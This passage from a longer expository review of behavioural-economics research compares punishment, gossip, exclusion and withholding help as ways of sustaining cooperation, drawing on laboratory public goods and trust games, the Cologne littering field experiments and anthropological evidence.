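Everyone played three versions of a public goods game, in varying order. Each version lasted six rounds, and no two people met more than once within a version. Players in groups of four received 10 points each, and the computer doubled their contributions and divided the total equally among them. The basic version had no other features. In the gossip version, each player could send a note about one group member to that person's next group. In the exclusion version, players read the notes and could then vote to exclude one person from the coming round. Two votes were enough to exclude a player, who then earned nothing.

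| Version | First-round contribution (out of 10) | Total contributions (out of 60) | Total earnings, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 | 78 |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | 90 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | about 85 |

(In a full group, average earnings are 60 points plus average contributions. The last estimate allows for the rounds that excluded players missed, and assumes that people contributed about as much in groups of three as in groups of four.)

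Exclusion clearly raised contributions. They rose over the rounds in this version but fell in the other two, and the average contribution of 42.9 counts each round an excluded player missed as zero. The threat of exclusion already raised contributions in the first round, before anyone had been excluded.

With exclusion, players missed about 15% of rounds, and on this estimate the group as a whole earned slightly less over six rounds than it did with gossip alone. But exclusion led the other versions in earnings per player by the fifth round and in earnings per group by the sixth, and earnings were still rising when the game ended. Total earnings would probably have been higher with exclusion in a longer game. Gächter and colleagues found a similar pattern with fines, which lowered earnings over 10 rounds but raised them over 50.

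Exclusion was also an unusually powerful sanction. When a group had only three members, the computer multiplied contributions by 1.5 instead of 2, so each point still returned half a point to every member. If three players contribute everything, each ends with 15 points whether the fourth contributes nothing or is absent. Excluding the free rider therefore takes away the 25 points he would have had, at no cost to the voters. A fine of that size would cost whoever imposed it more than 8 points at the usual rate of one point spent for every three deducted.

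A player gains only 5 points by free riding but loses 20 by missing the next round if everyone in that group contributes fully. Free riding therefore stops being profitable once it raises the chance of exclusion by more than 25 percentage points. If the group mistakenly votes out someone who would have contributed 10 points, that person loses 20 points and the other three players lose 5 each.

The voters seem to have made few serious mistakes. Players who contributed less than their group's average got worse notes and were more likely to miss the next round, and no group excluded its previous top contributors. Voters had plenty of information because players sent notes at more than 80% of their opportunities, even though they would never meet the person they described again. Sending notes was also free, which avoids the second-order free-rider problem.

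Players who had been excluded from a round contributed on average 2.9 points more than they had before it, while others raised their contributions by only 0.3 over the same period. Feinberg and colleagues take this as evidence that exclusion changed the players' behaviour. It may have, but low contributors also had more room to increase their contributions, and the researchers did not assign exclusion at random.

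### Gossip against fines

None of those groups could impose fines. *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) compared gossip with fines but did not test exclusion. In it, 265 Americans recruited online played four rounds of a similar game, again in groups of four, with 10 points each, a doubled pool and new partners every round. Some could send notes about other players to those players' future partners, some could fine others by spending points to take away three times as many, some could do both, and some could do neither.

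| Options | Contribution per round (out of 10) | Earnings over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 6.1 | 63.3 |
| Fines | about 6.7 | 48.5 |
| Gossip | about 7.1 | 66.7 |
| Gossip and fines | about 7.8 | 61.8 |

(These figures follow from the averages and differences that Wu and colleagues report.)

Gossip raised contributions by about one point a round, just short of statistical significance. Fines raised them by about 0.6 points, well short of significance, though they seemed to help more in the last two rounds than in the first two.

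Fines had a much larger effect on earnings. Players who could fine but not gossip spent an average of 1.2 points a round on fining others. Together with the fines they received, each player lost between 4 and 5 points a round and gained back only about 0.6 from the extra contributions.

Most of the benefit of gossip came from reducing this damage. Gossip alone added only about 3 points to earnings over the whole game, compared with having neither option. Adding gossip to fines raised earnings by 13 points, as spending on fines fell by about 60%. That fall is similar to the drop of almost two-thirds in Erfurt, although participants here could not refuse anyone a favour. Perhaps people who would otherwise have paid to show their disapproval were satisfied with writing something like "Not a good dude".

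The notes also affected how participants behaved in a later trust game with neither gossip nor fines. Those who had been able to gossip sent 7.9 of their 10 points to a stranger, compared with 6.4 for the others. As recipients, they returned 40% of what they received, compared with 32%. The earlier option to fine made no clear difference.

The design of *Gossip Versus Punishment* favoured gossip because the notes were free, the game lasted only four rounds, and punishers had no chance to meet a reformed free rider again. The experimenter filled in for missing participants in about one seat in six, always contributing half. The results were the same with or without these players.

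A fine also came from someone the free rider had just harmed, while a note influenced people he had not yet met. As in other public goods games, those people could not withhold cooperation from him alone. Players may have protected their reputations more out of pride or habit than from fear of a particular loss. In Feinberg and colleagues' gossip version, concern for reputation was not enough to stop contributions from falling.

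### What decides which response victims choose

Martin and Cushman suspected that people punish partners and leave them for different reasons. In their main experiment, one player divided $4 with another by choosing one of two dice to roll. The fair die had a two-in-three chance of splitting the money evenly and a one-in-three chance of giving it all to the roller. The selfish die reversed those odds. A roller who meant to be fair could therefore still end up with all the money.

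Some responders could raise or lower the roller's payoff by up to $2, at no cost to themselves. Of these 31 people, 14 took the roller's choice of die into account and 14 took the result into account. Responders who could instead change partners based their decision almost entirely on the choice of die. Martin and Cushman argue that this difference makes sense if punishment evolved to teach and leaving evolved to avoid future harm. A partner can learn even from being punished for an accident, but their intentions better predict what they will do next.

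*Cost and Normativity in Punishment and Partner Rejection* (Szanton, Martin and colleagues, 2024) treats this distinction as established, but a much larger experiment the same year found it less clear-cut. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* (Loustau, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same game online. In its second study, with 600 Americans, half could take 30 cents from a partner who divided $1 with them and half could replace the partner, both for free.

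| Partner's choice and the result | Punished | Replaced the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Fair choice, equal split | 10% | 4% |
| Fair choice, unequal split | 48% | 45% |
| Selfish choice, equal split | 18% | 44% |
| Selfish choice, unequal split | 63% | 87% |

Bad luck made people about 40 percentage points more likely to punish a partner and about 40 points more likely to replace one. The two responses differed when a partner tried to be selfish and failed, since people often replaced such a partner but seldom punished them. Replacing a fair but unlucky partner was a poor decision because the new one might well choose selfishly, yet 45% did it. Sensible predictions about the future are therefore not the only reason people leave.

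Loustau and colleagues, who were mainly interested in prejudice, told participants whether their partner shared their position on abortion. Participants punished 29% of partners on their own side and 42% of those on the other, but they replaced 44% of partners on their own side and 47% of those on the other. Leaving was apparently the fairer response, though the design may have contributed to this result, because a replacement always came from the same side as the old partner and so nobody could use the option to get away from political opponents.

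Arai and colleagues also examined whether behavior depends on how easily people think others can find new partners. They asked participants whether the people around them had many chances to meet others and would leave groups they disliked. In both countries, participants who thought so returned more in the trust game and paid less to punish. This fits the theory, since a partner with other options may leave rather than accept a fine, and a reputation for punishing might also put off future partners.

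Arai and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Barclay and Raihani's finding that people punished more when they could switch. One difference is that a punisher who can leave is safe from retaliation, whereas a punisher whose partner can leave may lose a useful relationship. Barclay and Raihani's evidence is also stronger, because they changed whether players could switch, while Arai and colleagues' main result is a correlation. Arai and colleagues did vary a hint about switching within the game, and participants noticed it, but participants' beliefs about their lives outside the laboratory predicted their behavior better.

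## Are people who punish preferred as partners?

A reputation for punishing could put off future partners or attract them. The woman who gives up an afternoon to report the stallholder gets nothing back from him. But if other traders hear about it and become keener to deal with her, she may make up for the lost afternoon and no longer be worse off than the people who left the reporting to someone else.

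Onlookers could reward a punisher, or they could choose her as a partner and trust her with more. Barclay, in *Reputational benefits for altruistic punishment* (2006), points out that rewards raise the second-order free-rider problem again, because a person who rewards a punisher gives up something to benefit everybody. Trust doesn't have this drawback. If punishers are more honest than other people, anyone looking for a partner has a selfish reason to prefer them.

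### How a fine could show that someone is honest

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, turned this idea into a model. Clara is deciding whether to take Anna as a partner. In the model, trustworthy people earn most by cooperating when someone trusts them, while exploitative people earn most by cheating. Clara doesn't know which kind of person Anna is and can see only whether Anna paid to punish Ben, who had been selfish towards somebody else.

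Anna sometimes loses less by punishing than she would gain from a partnership with Clara, and sometimes loses more. The key assumption is that the loss is more often small for trustworthy people. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons. First, incentives that make honesty profitable for someone, such as rewards from a leader who wants cooperation, probably also make it profitable to protect others from harm. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can shield them from retaliation or join in the punishing.

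Suppose half of all people are trustworthy, and Clara gains 1 point from a trustworthy partner but loses 2 from an exploitative one. Punishing requires little sacrifice from 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people, and only these people punish. Out of 1,000 people, 200 trustworthy and 50 exploitative people punish. Clara gains an average of 0.4 points with a partner picked from these 250 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) and loses an average of 0.8 with one picked from the other 750, of whom 450 are exploitative. She should therefore accept only punishers, which gives Anna a reason to punish.

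More generally, let *b* be the share of trustworthy people times Clara's gain from accepting one, and *c* the share of exploitative people times her loss from accepting one. In the example, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1. Clara benefits from accepting punishers if trustworthy people are more than *c*/*b* times as likely as exploitative people to lose little by punishing. Here they are four times as likely, and the threshold is 2. She benefits from rejecting everyone else if exploitative people are more than *b*/*c* times as likely as trustworthy people to lose a lot by punishing. Here they are 1.5 times as likely, and the threshold is 0.5.

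Now suppose Anna could also have helped someone at some sacrifice to herself, and that helping is easy for 80% of trustworthy people but only 10% of exploitative ones. If how hard people find punishing is unrelated to how hard they find helping, 40 trustworthy and 45 exploitative people out of 1,000 find punishing easy and helping hard. Someone who punishes but doesn't help is now more likely to be exploitative than trustworthy, so Clara should turn them away. She should accept people who help but don't punish, since 240 of those are trustworthy and only 45 are exploitative. The only stable outcome is then that people help and Clara ignores punishment.

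### Trust in punishers and in people who share

Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions online with 1,199 pairs. The first player in each pair took part in a third-party punishment game with other people. Some could pay to punish a player who refused to share money, some decided whether to share themselves, and some made both decisions, with different people each time. The second player then decided how much money to send the first, depending on what the first had done. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the first player chose how much to return.

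| | Could only punish | Could punish and share | Could only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra money sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points | – |
| Extra money punishers returned | 8 points | −0.3 points | – |
| Players who shared | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra money sent to sharers | – | 37 points | 39 points |
| Extra money sharers returned | – | 22 points | 25 points |

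(The points are percentage points, and compare punishers with non-punishers and sharers with non-sharers.)

When people knew only whether a player had punished, they trusted punishers more, and punishers did return more than others. When they also knew whether the player had shared, they paid little attention to punishment, and punishers no longer returned more. Sharing was almost as useful a clue when people also knew about punishment.

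The comparison was bound to favour sharing, as Jordan and colleagues intended, because sharing money with one stranger is nearly the same act as returning it to another. They did not vary what punishing or honesty cost each player, so the results can't confirm the model's explanation of why punishers are trustworthy. A simpler explanation is that people who dislike selfishness both punish it and avoid being selfish themselves. Jordan and colleagues reply that participants bring habits from daily life, where the costs do vary.

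People might also send punishers money out of fear. To test this, Jordan and colleagues had another 421 people play an *ultimatum game* instead of the trust game. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing, so it makes sense to offer more to someone vengeful. The 421 players offered punishers only 3 points more than non-punishers, while 405 people in the trust game again sent punishers 16 points more. Fear seems to have mattered much more in the Swiss game of dos Santos and colleagues, where punishers could retaliate.

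### Trust after a shared project

Ten years earlier, Barclay had found some of the first evidence of trust in punishers, among students at McMaster University in Canada. The students played a public goods game in groups of four and could pay to fine each other. Each fine took away three times what the punisher paid. Each student then decided how much to entrust to each of the other members.

In two of the experiments, the other three members were computer programs that the students took for people. One was a free rider, one contributed and fined the free rider, and one contributed as much or nearly as much but fined nobody. After one round, 22 students trusted the punisher and the non-punisher about equally. After five rounds, 27 other students trusted the punisher slightly more on average. Sixteen of the 27 sent the same amount to both, and nine of the remaining 11 favoured the punisher.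 The difference came from students who had spent more than most on fining the free rider.

Over five rounds, students could see that the free rider's low contributions were deliberate. They also saw him contribute more after the fines, although the program raised his contributions regardless of what anyone did. Barclay suggests that people may need to see both the offence and the benefit of punishing it before they think better of a punisher.

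In the last experiment, 60 students played five rounds with one another. They placed more trust in members who had fined the lowest contributors, and less in members who had fined people without such a reason. Of the 113 fines, 49 were unjustified in this way, and nearly half of those were immediate retaliation for an earlier fine. Members who imposed justified fines earned no less than others in their group, apparently because the extra trust made up for what they had spent on fining.

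Barclay found no sign that punishers justified this trust by returning more money than others did, though only 30 students in the last experiment had to decide how much to return. Students also didn't return more money to punishers, so they seem to have trusted them because they expected honesty, not because they felt grateful. The free rider had harmed both the punishers and the people judging them.

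### Fines that players paid to hide

Five years later, Rockenbach and Milinski's *To qualify as a social partner, humans hide severe punishment* (2011) found no preference for punishers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Punishment of egoistic behaviour is not rewarded*, four people played 15 rounds of a public goods game in which the experimenters doubled all contributions, while a fifth person observed. The observer could then take one player's place and join the other three. Replacing a random player was free, but the observer could pay to choose which player to replace.

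One version of the game had no other features, another allowed fines, and the third allowed fines and let players give each other money. Players could pay to hide a decision from the observer, and observers could pay to hide whom they were watching.

Players paid to hide selfish decisions, and they also paid to hide severe fines they had imposed. But the observers chose partners by how much they had contributed, and whether someone had punished others did not seem to matter.

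The players may have misjudged the observers, as people in other experiments misjudged how often bystanders would punish. But observers could respond only to the fines they saw. If players hid the harshest ones, the visible fines were presumably milder than average, and we can't tell from the result how observers would have reacted to the hidden ones. An observer about to join the group also had reasons both to keep a punisher and to remove one, since a punisher might make the other members contribute but might also fine the observer.

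Barclay's programmed contributors gave the same total over five rounds, so students could tell them apart mainly by their fines. Rockenbach and Milinski's observers could instead choose partners by their contributions, and a high contributor benefits the other players in a public goods game. This probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, but not all of it, because justified fines still predicted trust in Barclay's last experiment, where contributions varied freely but did not predict trust.

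### Bystanders who punish and bystanders who help

Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, gave punishers a better chance to make a good impression. The punishers were bystanders, and each cent they spent took only one cent from the target, so they couldn't get ahead of the target by punishing.

The 2,253 online participants included 902 dictators, who divided 50 cents with someone else either equally or 45 to 5. Another 902 were bystanders with 50 cents each. Half could spend up to 45 cents to punish an unfair dictator, and the other half to compensate the victim. The remaining 449 were potential partners, who could each entrust up to 30 cents to a bystander in a trust game.

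Some bystanders knew that the partner would never learn what they had done. Others knew that the partner would find out, and a third group knew that the partner would use this information to choose between them and a rival. Bystanders spent an average of 9 cents on punishing and 16 cents on helping. Compared with when their choices stayed secret, they spent about 5 cents more when the partner would find out and about 8 cents more when they also had to compete with a rival. The 3-cent difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so competition had no clear additional effect.

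This was true of helping as well as punishing, even though earlier experiments had found that people compete to look generous. Batistoni and colleagues suggest that the prize was too uncertain, because the partner could choose a bystander and then send nothing. The competition result is therefore not good evidence that punishment in particular is a poor way to attract partners, and the partners' choices are more informative.

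| | Punishing | Helping |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who spent anything | 42% | 71% |
| Average spending by those who did | 21 cents | 22 cents |
| Times the partner chose the higher spender | 36 of 56 | 63 of 65 |
| Estimated gain from spending that much when a rival spends nothing | 16 cents | 40 cents |

(The second and last rows are calculations from the published averages. The last combines the chance of being chosen with the finding that each extra 10 cents of spending brought about 3 cents more trust, and it assumes that bystanders returned a third of what they received.)

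On these figures, punishers recovered most of what they spent, while helpers got back much more than they spent. Barclay had predicted in 2006 that a single trust game would not fully repay punishers. If it did, he argued, people who intended to keep all the money would punish too, and observers would stop trusting punishers. The same argument should apply to helpers, yet they made a profit, so observers may not be as suspicious as Barclay assumed. A longer partnership would be worth more than a single trust game.

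Doing nothing hurt a bystander's reputation much more when the bystander could have helped than when the bystander could have punished. Partners chose the lower spender 20 times out of 56 when bystanders could punish, but only 2 times out of 65 when bystanders could help. This made sense, because bystanders who spent nothing on helping were less trustworthy than those who spent nothing on punishing. Many participants found the game confusing, and half of the partners who learned what bystanders had done failed at least one question about the rules. Leaving out those who failed did not weaken the link between spending and trust.

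In *Third-party punishers are rewarded, but third-party helpers even more so*, Raihani and Bshary (2015) found that people rewarded bystanders who punished a selfish player more than those who did nothing, but rewarded bystanders who helped the victim most of all. In *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, which covers 24 studies with 21,296 people, Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021) found that even observers who favoured punishment preferred to cooperate with someone who compensated the victim.

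Observers may give punishers less credit than helpers because there are more reasons to punish than to help, including spite and a wish to look tough. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (2024) found that people look more trustworthy when they help without weighing the personal cost, but not when they punish without weighing it. *Both Loved and Feared* (2014) found that observers viewed third-party punishers as both formidable and likeable, but suggested that only dominant people may be able to gain this reputation.

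### When punishing attracts partners

Most of these results make sense if observers use punishment as a clue about a potential partner when they have no better information. Players in the experiment by Jordan and colleagues largely stopped using it once they knew who had shared, and Rockenbach and Milinski's observers could see contributions from the start. But the option of helping instead can't fully explain why punishing attracts partners less than helping does. In the experiment by Batistoni and colleagues, no bystander could choose between the two, and the higher spender still had a much smaller advantage when the money went on fines than when it went on help.

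It also matters whether the punisher was the victim. In *Why we don't always punish* (2019), people chose partners for a trust game after seeing how the candidates had responded to an unfair offer. They were much more likely to choose someone who had responded punitively on another person's behalf than someone who had done so as the victim, perhaps because a victim's fine looks like revenge. They still preferred third parties who compensated victims. Arai and colleagues found that people who had been punished became less likely to choose the partner who had punished them.

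The woman at the market would therefore gain most from reporting the stallholder if the other traders knew about the broken watch and that he had never cheated her, but knew little else about her. If they had also seen her give the buyer a working watch, they would probably care less about the report.

### Punishers compared with people who refuse

None of these experiments compares someone who punished a defector with someone who merely refused to help him. The non-punishers simply kept their money, and the offender had not asked them for anything they could refuse. In *Why we don't always punish*, people preferred victims who had accepted an unfair offer 73% of the time, but preferred third parties who had accepted an unfair offer made to someone else only 45% of the time. Letting someone else suffer a loss apparently looks worse than putting up with one's own. But accepting the offer doesn't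 reduce what the offender earns, as refusing to help him later would.

Two experiments with helping games come closer to testing whether people prefer punishers as partners. In Ule and colleagues' game, punishers earned far less than people who only withheld help, but earnings don't show whom observers would have chosen as a partner. In Tanaka and colleagues' experiment, people who refused to help got more help themselves if they threw away the money they had saved by refusing, but nobody paid to harm a defector.

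Ozaki and Ihara (2025) say the idea that punishers gain a reputation for trustworthiness is still understudied, and the signalling model doesn't establish whether punishers would do better than refusers. Refusing to help Ben can't by itself prove that Anna is honest, because refusing saves her money. But if Clara has often seen Anna help other people, she already has better evidence of Anna's honesty than she would get from seeing her pay to fine Ben. Anna might then do best to refuse Ben and keep her money, as long as Clara doesn't think worse of her for refusing.

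## Do people punish or withhold help outside the laboratory?

Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014), in *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, studied whether people confront a litterer or refuse to help them. The experiment took place on platforms at the two busiest railway stations in Cologne, with a sample of 447. The passengers did not know they were in an experiment. A drama student dropped a paper coffee cup near a passenger, who could tell the student to pick it up. In some trials the student then dropped a pile of books, apparently by accident. The passenger could confront the student, withhold help with the books, or do both.

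The University of Cologne's summary, *How do we punish norm violators?* (2014), reports that 17.0% of passengers confronted the litterer when no books fell, but only 6.8% did when books fell and they could also refuse to help. This 60% fall is close to the drop in fines in Erfurt when players could also refuse favours. Passengers helped 18.6% of litterers pick up their books, compared with 39.7% of people who had not littered.

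Most passengers who did not help a litterer pick up their books would not have helped anyone else either. About 21 in 100 passengers withheld help because of the littering, which is still three times as many as spoke up about it.

People walking through a park in the Netherlands also withheld help from those who had broken a social norm. In *Intuitive cooperation in The Hague*, Artavia (2016) had an actor drop a glove in front of them and varied how long they had to decide before they reached it. They helped norm violators less often than they helped other actors, by about 20 percentage points when they had little time and up to 36 when they had more. Because the difference remained when people had more time to decide, their refusals were apparently not just impulsive anger.

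The Cologne team also tested whether people who confront litterers benefit from doing so. One actor littered, a second told the first off, and the second then dropped some books. Passengers helped this second actor no more often than someone who had done nothing, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*. This is at odds with Raihani and Bshary's laboratory finding that people reward third-party punishers. The result is weaker evidence about trust, because a passenger who concluded that the second actor must be honest had no use for that information when the two would probably never meet again.

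### Small and large offences

The team returned in May 2015 to test whether worse offences brought more punishment. In Balafoutas and colleagues' 2016 study, women threw either an empty cup or a large paper bag of rubbish onto the platform, each time near a passenger standing alone. The study included 404 passengers.

| | Cup | Bag of rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger confronted her, no books dropped | 18.6% | 21.0% |
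| Passenger confronted her, books dropped | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| Passenger helped with the books | 13.0% | 11.8% |

Across both kinds of litter, the rate of confrontation fell from 19.8% to 9.4% when passengers could withhold help. Litterers received help far less often than people who had not littered, who received it 42.9% of the time. The 42.9% figure comes from the 2014 study, so passengers were not randomly assigned between the two groups, but a gap of 30 percentage points is hard to explain by the difference in year.

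Whether passengers replaced one response with the other is less certain. The books fell 10 to 15 seconds after the litter, so they can only have influenced passengers who had not yet spoken. If they halved the number of confrontations, at least half of the passengers who speak up must normally take longer than that. This is possible, since people may need time to work up the courage. But the falling books may also have interrupted passengers, or made them feel that the woman had had enough bad luck. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed trials with another distraction that gave passengers no chance to help.

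Neither response grew with the size of the offence. In Cologne, the confrontation rate was 19% for the smaller offence and 21% for the larger one. Balafoutas and colleagues calculate that players in earlier public goods games spent at least 2.25 times as much on punishing large free riders as small ones. A similar increase in Cologne would have raised the rate from 19% to about 42%. The study was large enough to rule out a doubling, but it could have missed an increase of ten percentage points. Passengers who spoke up were no harsher about the bag.

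The result for withholding help is weaker. Only 13% of passengers helped a woman who had dropped a cup, so the rate had little room to fall. Picking up even one book counted as help, so harsher refusal could show up only as more passengers refusing. In a survey at the same stations, 90% of those who said they would refuse to help at least one of the two litterers would refuse both, so a dropped cup seems to have been enough reason to refuse.

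On these figures, someone who has already decided to drop the cup has nothing more to fear from dropping the whole bag.

### What confronting someone adds to a fine

A passenger who tells off a litterer and an observer who pays to fine a player in a game both go to some trouble over an offence that barely affects them, and neither can expect to meet the offender again. But a fine destroys money, while a rebuke may do no more than embarrass the litterer. A rebuke can also undo the harm, if the litterer picks up the cup.

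The larger difference is the risk to the punisher. An experimenter sets in advance what it costs to fine someone, and in most games the target can't hit back. On a platform, the passenger has to guess how the litterer will react. In another survey by Balafoutas and colleagues, 60% of the people who disliked the littering but would not confront the litterer said they feared retaliation. The share was 54% for the cup and 67% for the bag, which may be why the bag did not bring more confrontations. Someone who throws down a whole bag of rubbish may seem more likely to retaliate. However, that difference was only just statistically significant, and people don't always know why they keep quiet.

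Retaliation can greatly increase what a punisher expects to lose. In the example from Ohtsuki and colleagues, a punisher gives up 0.5 to take 2 from a defector. If one defector in four retaliates by taking 2 from the punisher, the punisher's expected loss rises to 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, which is twice the original loss and as much as a player gives up to help somebody. *Reciprocity* (Guala, 2012), a review of evidence from experiments, anthropology and history, reports a retaliation rate of roughly one in four in the few experiments that allow it. In those experiments, punishment no longer raised cooperation, and players' earnings were among the lowest in any public goods game.

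Passengers seem to have judged the risk of confronting a litterer by the litterer's sex. In the 2014 study, they were nearly five times as likely to tell off a woman as a man, but they punished men more often by refusing to help. The Cologne summary suggests that people expect less trouble from women. People may also judge women more strictly for littering, though that would not explain why passengers withheld help from men more often.

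At the stations, Balafoutas and colleagues approached only passengers who were standing alone, which made confrontation easier because nobody could leave it to another bystander. On a crowded platform or in a market, the second-order free-rider problem would arise again.

### Two weeks of other people's bad behaviour

Molho and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour than littering on a platform. They asked 257 adults in the Netherlands to report by phone, each evening for two weeks, on behaviour they thought wrong. Participants could describe one thing somebody had done to them and one thing somebody had done to another person. The paper's abstract gives the total as 1,507 violations, but its methods section gives 1,468.

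| Response | All events | When the participant was present |
|---|---|---|
| Gossiped about the offender | 44.1% | 45.9% |
| Confronted the offender | 35.4% | 42.6% |
| Avoided the offender | 34.8% | 37.4% |

Participants confronted offenders much more often here than in Cologne, but many of the offenders were relatives, friends or colleagues. Participants confronted the offender far less often when one stranger had wronged another, which is the situation in most third-party games.

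Victims and onlookers reported about equally strong urges to punish, but the odds of confronting the offender were roughly three times as high for victims (calculated from the published estimate). Victims in Fehr and Fischbacher's study also punished harder than outsiders did. The diaries suggest that onlookers hold back even when they want to see the offender punished as much as victims do, presumably because they have less to gain.

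People also confronted offenders more when they cared about them and when they had more power than the offender. They used gossip and avoidance more when they had less power and when they cared less about the offender. When they thought the act more seriously wrong, they gossiped about and avoided the offender more, but confronted the offender slightly less. Anger was associated with every kind of response, and disgust mainly with gossip and avoidance.

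This pattern makes sense if people weigh what they could gain by changing someone's behaviour against what that person might do to them. People benefit when a friend behaves better, and a friend is unlikely to hit them. The pattern also fits Martin and Cushman's idea that people punish to teach and leave to avoid harm.

The diaries and the Cologne experiment gave partly different results for serious offences. Neither found that people confront worse offenders more, but in the diaries people did avoid them more. This is probably because the diaries covered a much wider range of offences, whereas even the worse offence in Cologne, involving a bag of rubbish, was only littering.

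The diaries can't establish causes, and they rely on participants' own accounts of how wrong the act was and how they responded. Reporting every evening may also have made participants quicker to notice and challenge bad behaviour. Molho and colleagues did not measure whether gossip harmed the offender, and some gossip, such as complaining to a friend about a rude shop assistant, probably punishes no one.

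### Guala's challenge

Guala accepts that experiments on costly punishment, in which individuals give up something of their own to punish others, reveal how people feel about free riders. But he found almost no evidence that the same mechanism sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. He thinks many writers on costly punishment confuse these two claims.

One would expect to find punishment in small societies without police or courts. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of it among the Ju/'hoansi, a foraging people of southern Africa. Most of the punishment was verbal. She estimated that 8% of the episodes had bad consequences for the punishers, including broken relationships as well as injuries, and none of those cases concerned sharing or free riding. Physical confrontation occurred in 2% of episodes and never led to serious injury. Guala concedes that people in such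 societies kill one another, but mostly over sex, and the revenge that follows tends to break groups up.

The Hadza of Tanzania told another anthropologist, Frank Marlowe, that they "move away from" people who are lazy or stingy. They were also among the least willing to punish in Henrich and colleagues' experiment.

Guala's most detailed case is from the Mbuti of central Congo, who hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The other hunters mocked him, and at a meeting one of them calmly invited him to leave if he thought himself too important for the group. His group of three or four families was too small to hunt alone, so he apologised. The others then took all his meat, and later one of them brought Cephu's family some food.

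Cephu lost something, but hardly anybody gave up anything to make him lose it. The hunters acted together, so he had no hope of retaliating, and they ate the meat instead of destroying it. Because they shared what little risk there was, the second-order free-rider problem hardly arose.

Larger communities often arranged for someone to profit from punishing. Between about 1200 and 1800, villages in the Trentino region of the Italian Alps adopted charters to protect their common pastures. Guards could fine people who broke the rules and keep a third of the money. Alam and Rai's players, by contrast, shared less when punishers earned a bonus. The villagers had less reason than those players to suspect that someone had punished them merely for the money, because they had agreed on the rules themselves and had a court to settle disputes. Guards also collected most of their fines from outsiders.

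### Is rare punishment a sign that it doesn't matter?

A commentary published with Guala's article replies that field evidence is not straightforward to interpret, and that concern for others probably plays a part outside the laboratory too. The strongest reason to doubt Guala's reading is that punishment should be rare wherever the threat of it works. In Gächter and colleagues' 50-round games and among the children in Meran, people cooperated more even though there was little punishment. An anthropologist could therefore spend years among people who fear punishment and hardly ever see it happen.

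This is a good objection to counting episodes, but it doesn't show that people fear costly punishment, because the threat of losing partners would leave just as few traces. To tell the two apart, we would have to know what potential free riders are afraid of. Cephu gave in when he faced hunting without the others, but that is a single case. Guala admits that the evidence from small societies is mostly anecdotal and that nobody has measured the costs and benefits precisely.

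He also pointed out that there had been no natural field experiments on costly punishment, meaning experiments in ordinary surroundings on people who don't know they are taking part. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis soon reported one in *Norm enforcement in the city* (2012), two years before the first Cologne results. They ran it in the main subway station in Athens, where some passengers confronted people who broke the rules. According to The Psychologist's report on an international follow-up, city dwellers sometimes intervene when somebody spoils their surroundings, but seldom where the surroundings are already in a bad state.

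These experiments answer part of Guala's challenge, since they show that some people will take a risk to correct a stranger when they have nothing obvious to gain. They don't show that this deters misbehavior. The litterers in Cologne were actors following a script, so the researchers could observe how passengers responded, but not whether scolding real litterers, or refusing to help them pick up dropped books, would have stopped them from littering again.
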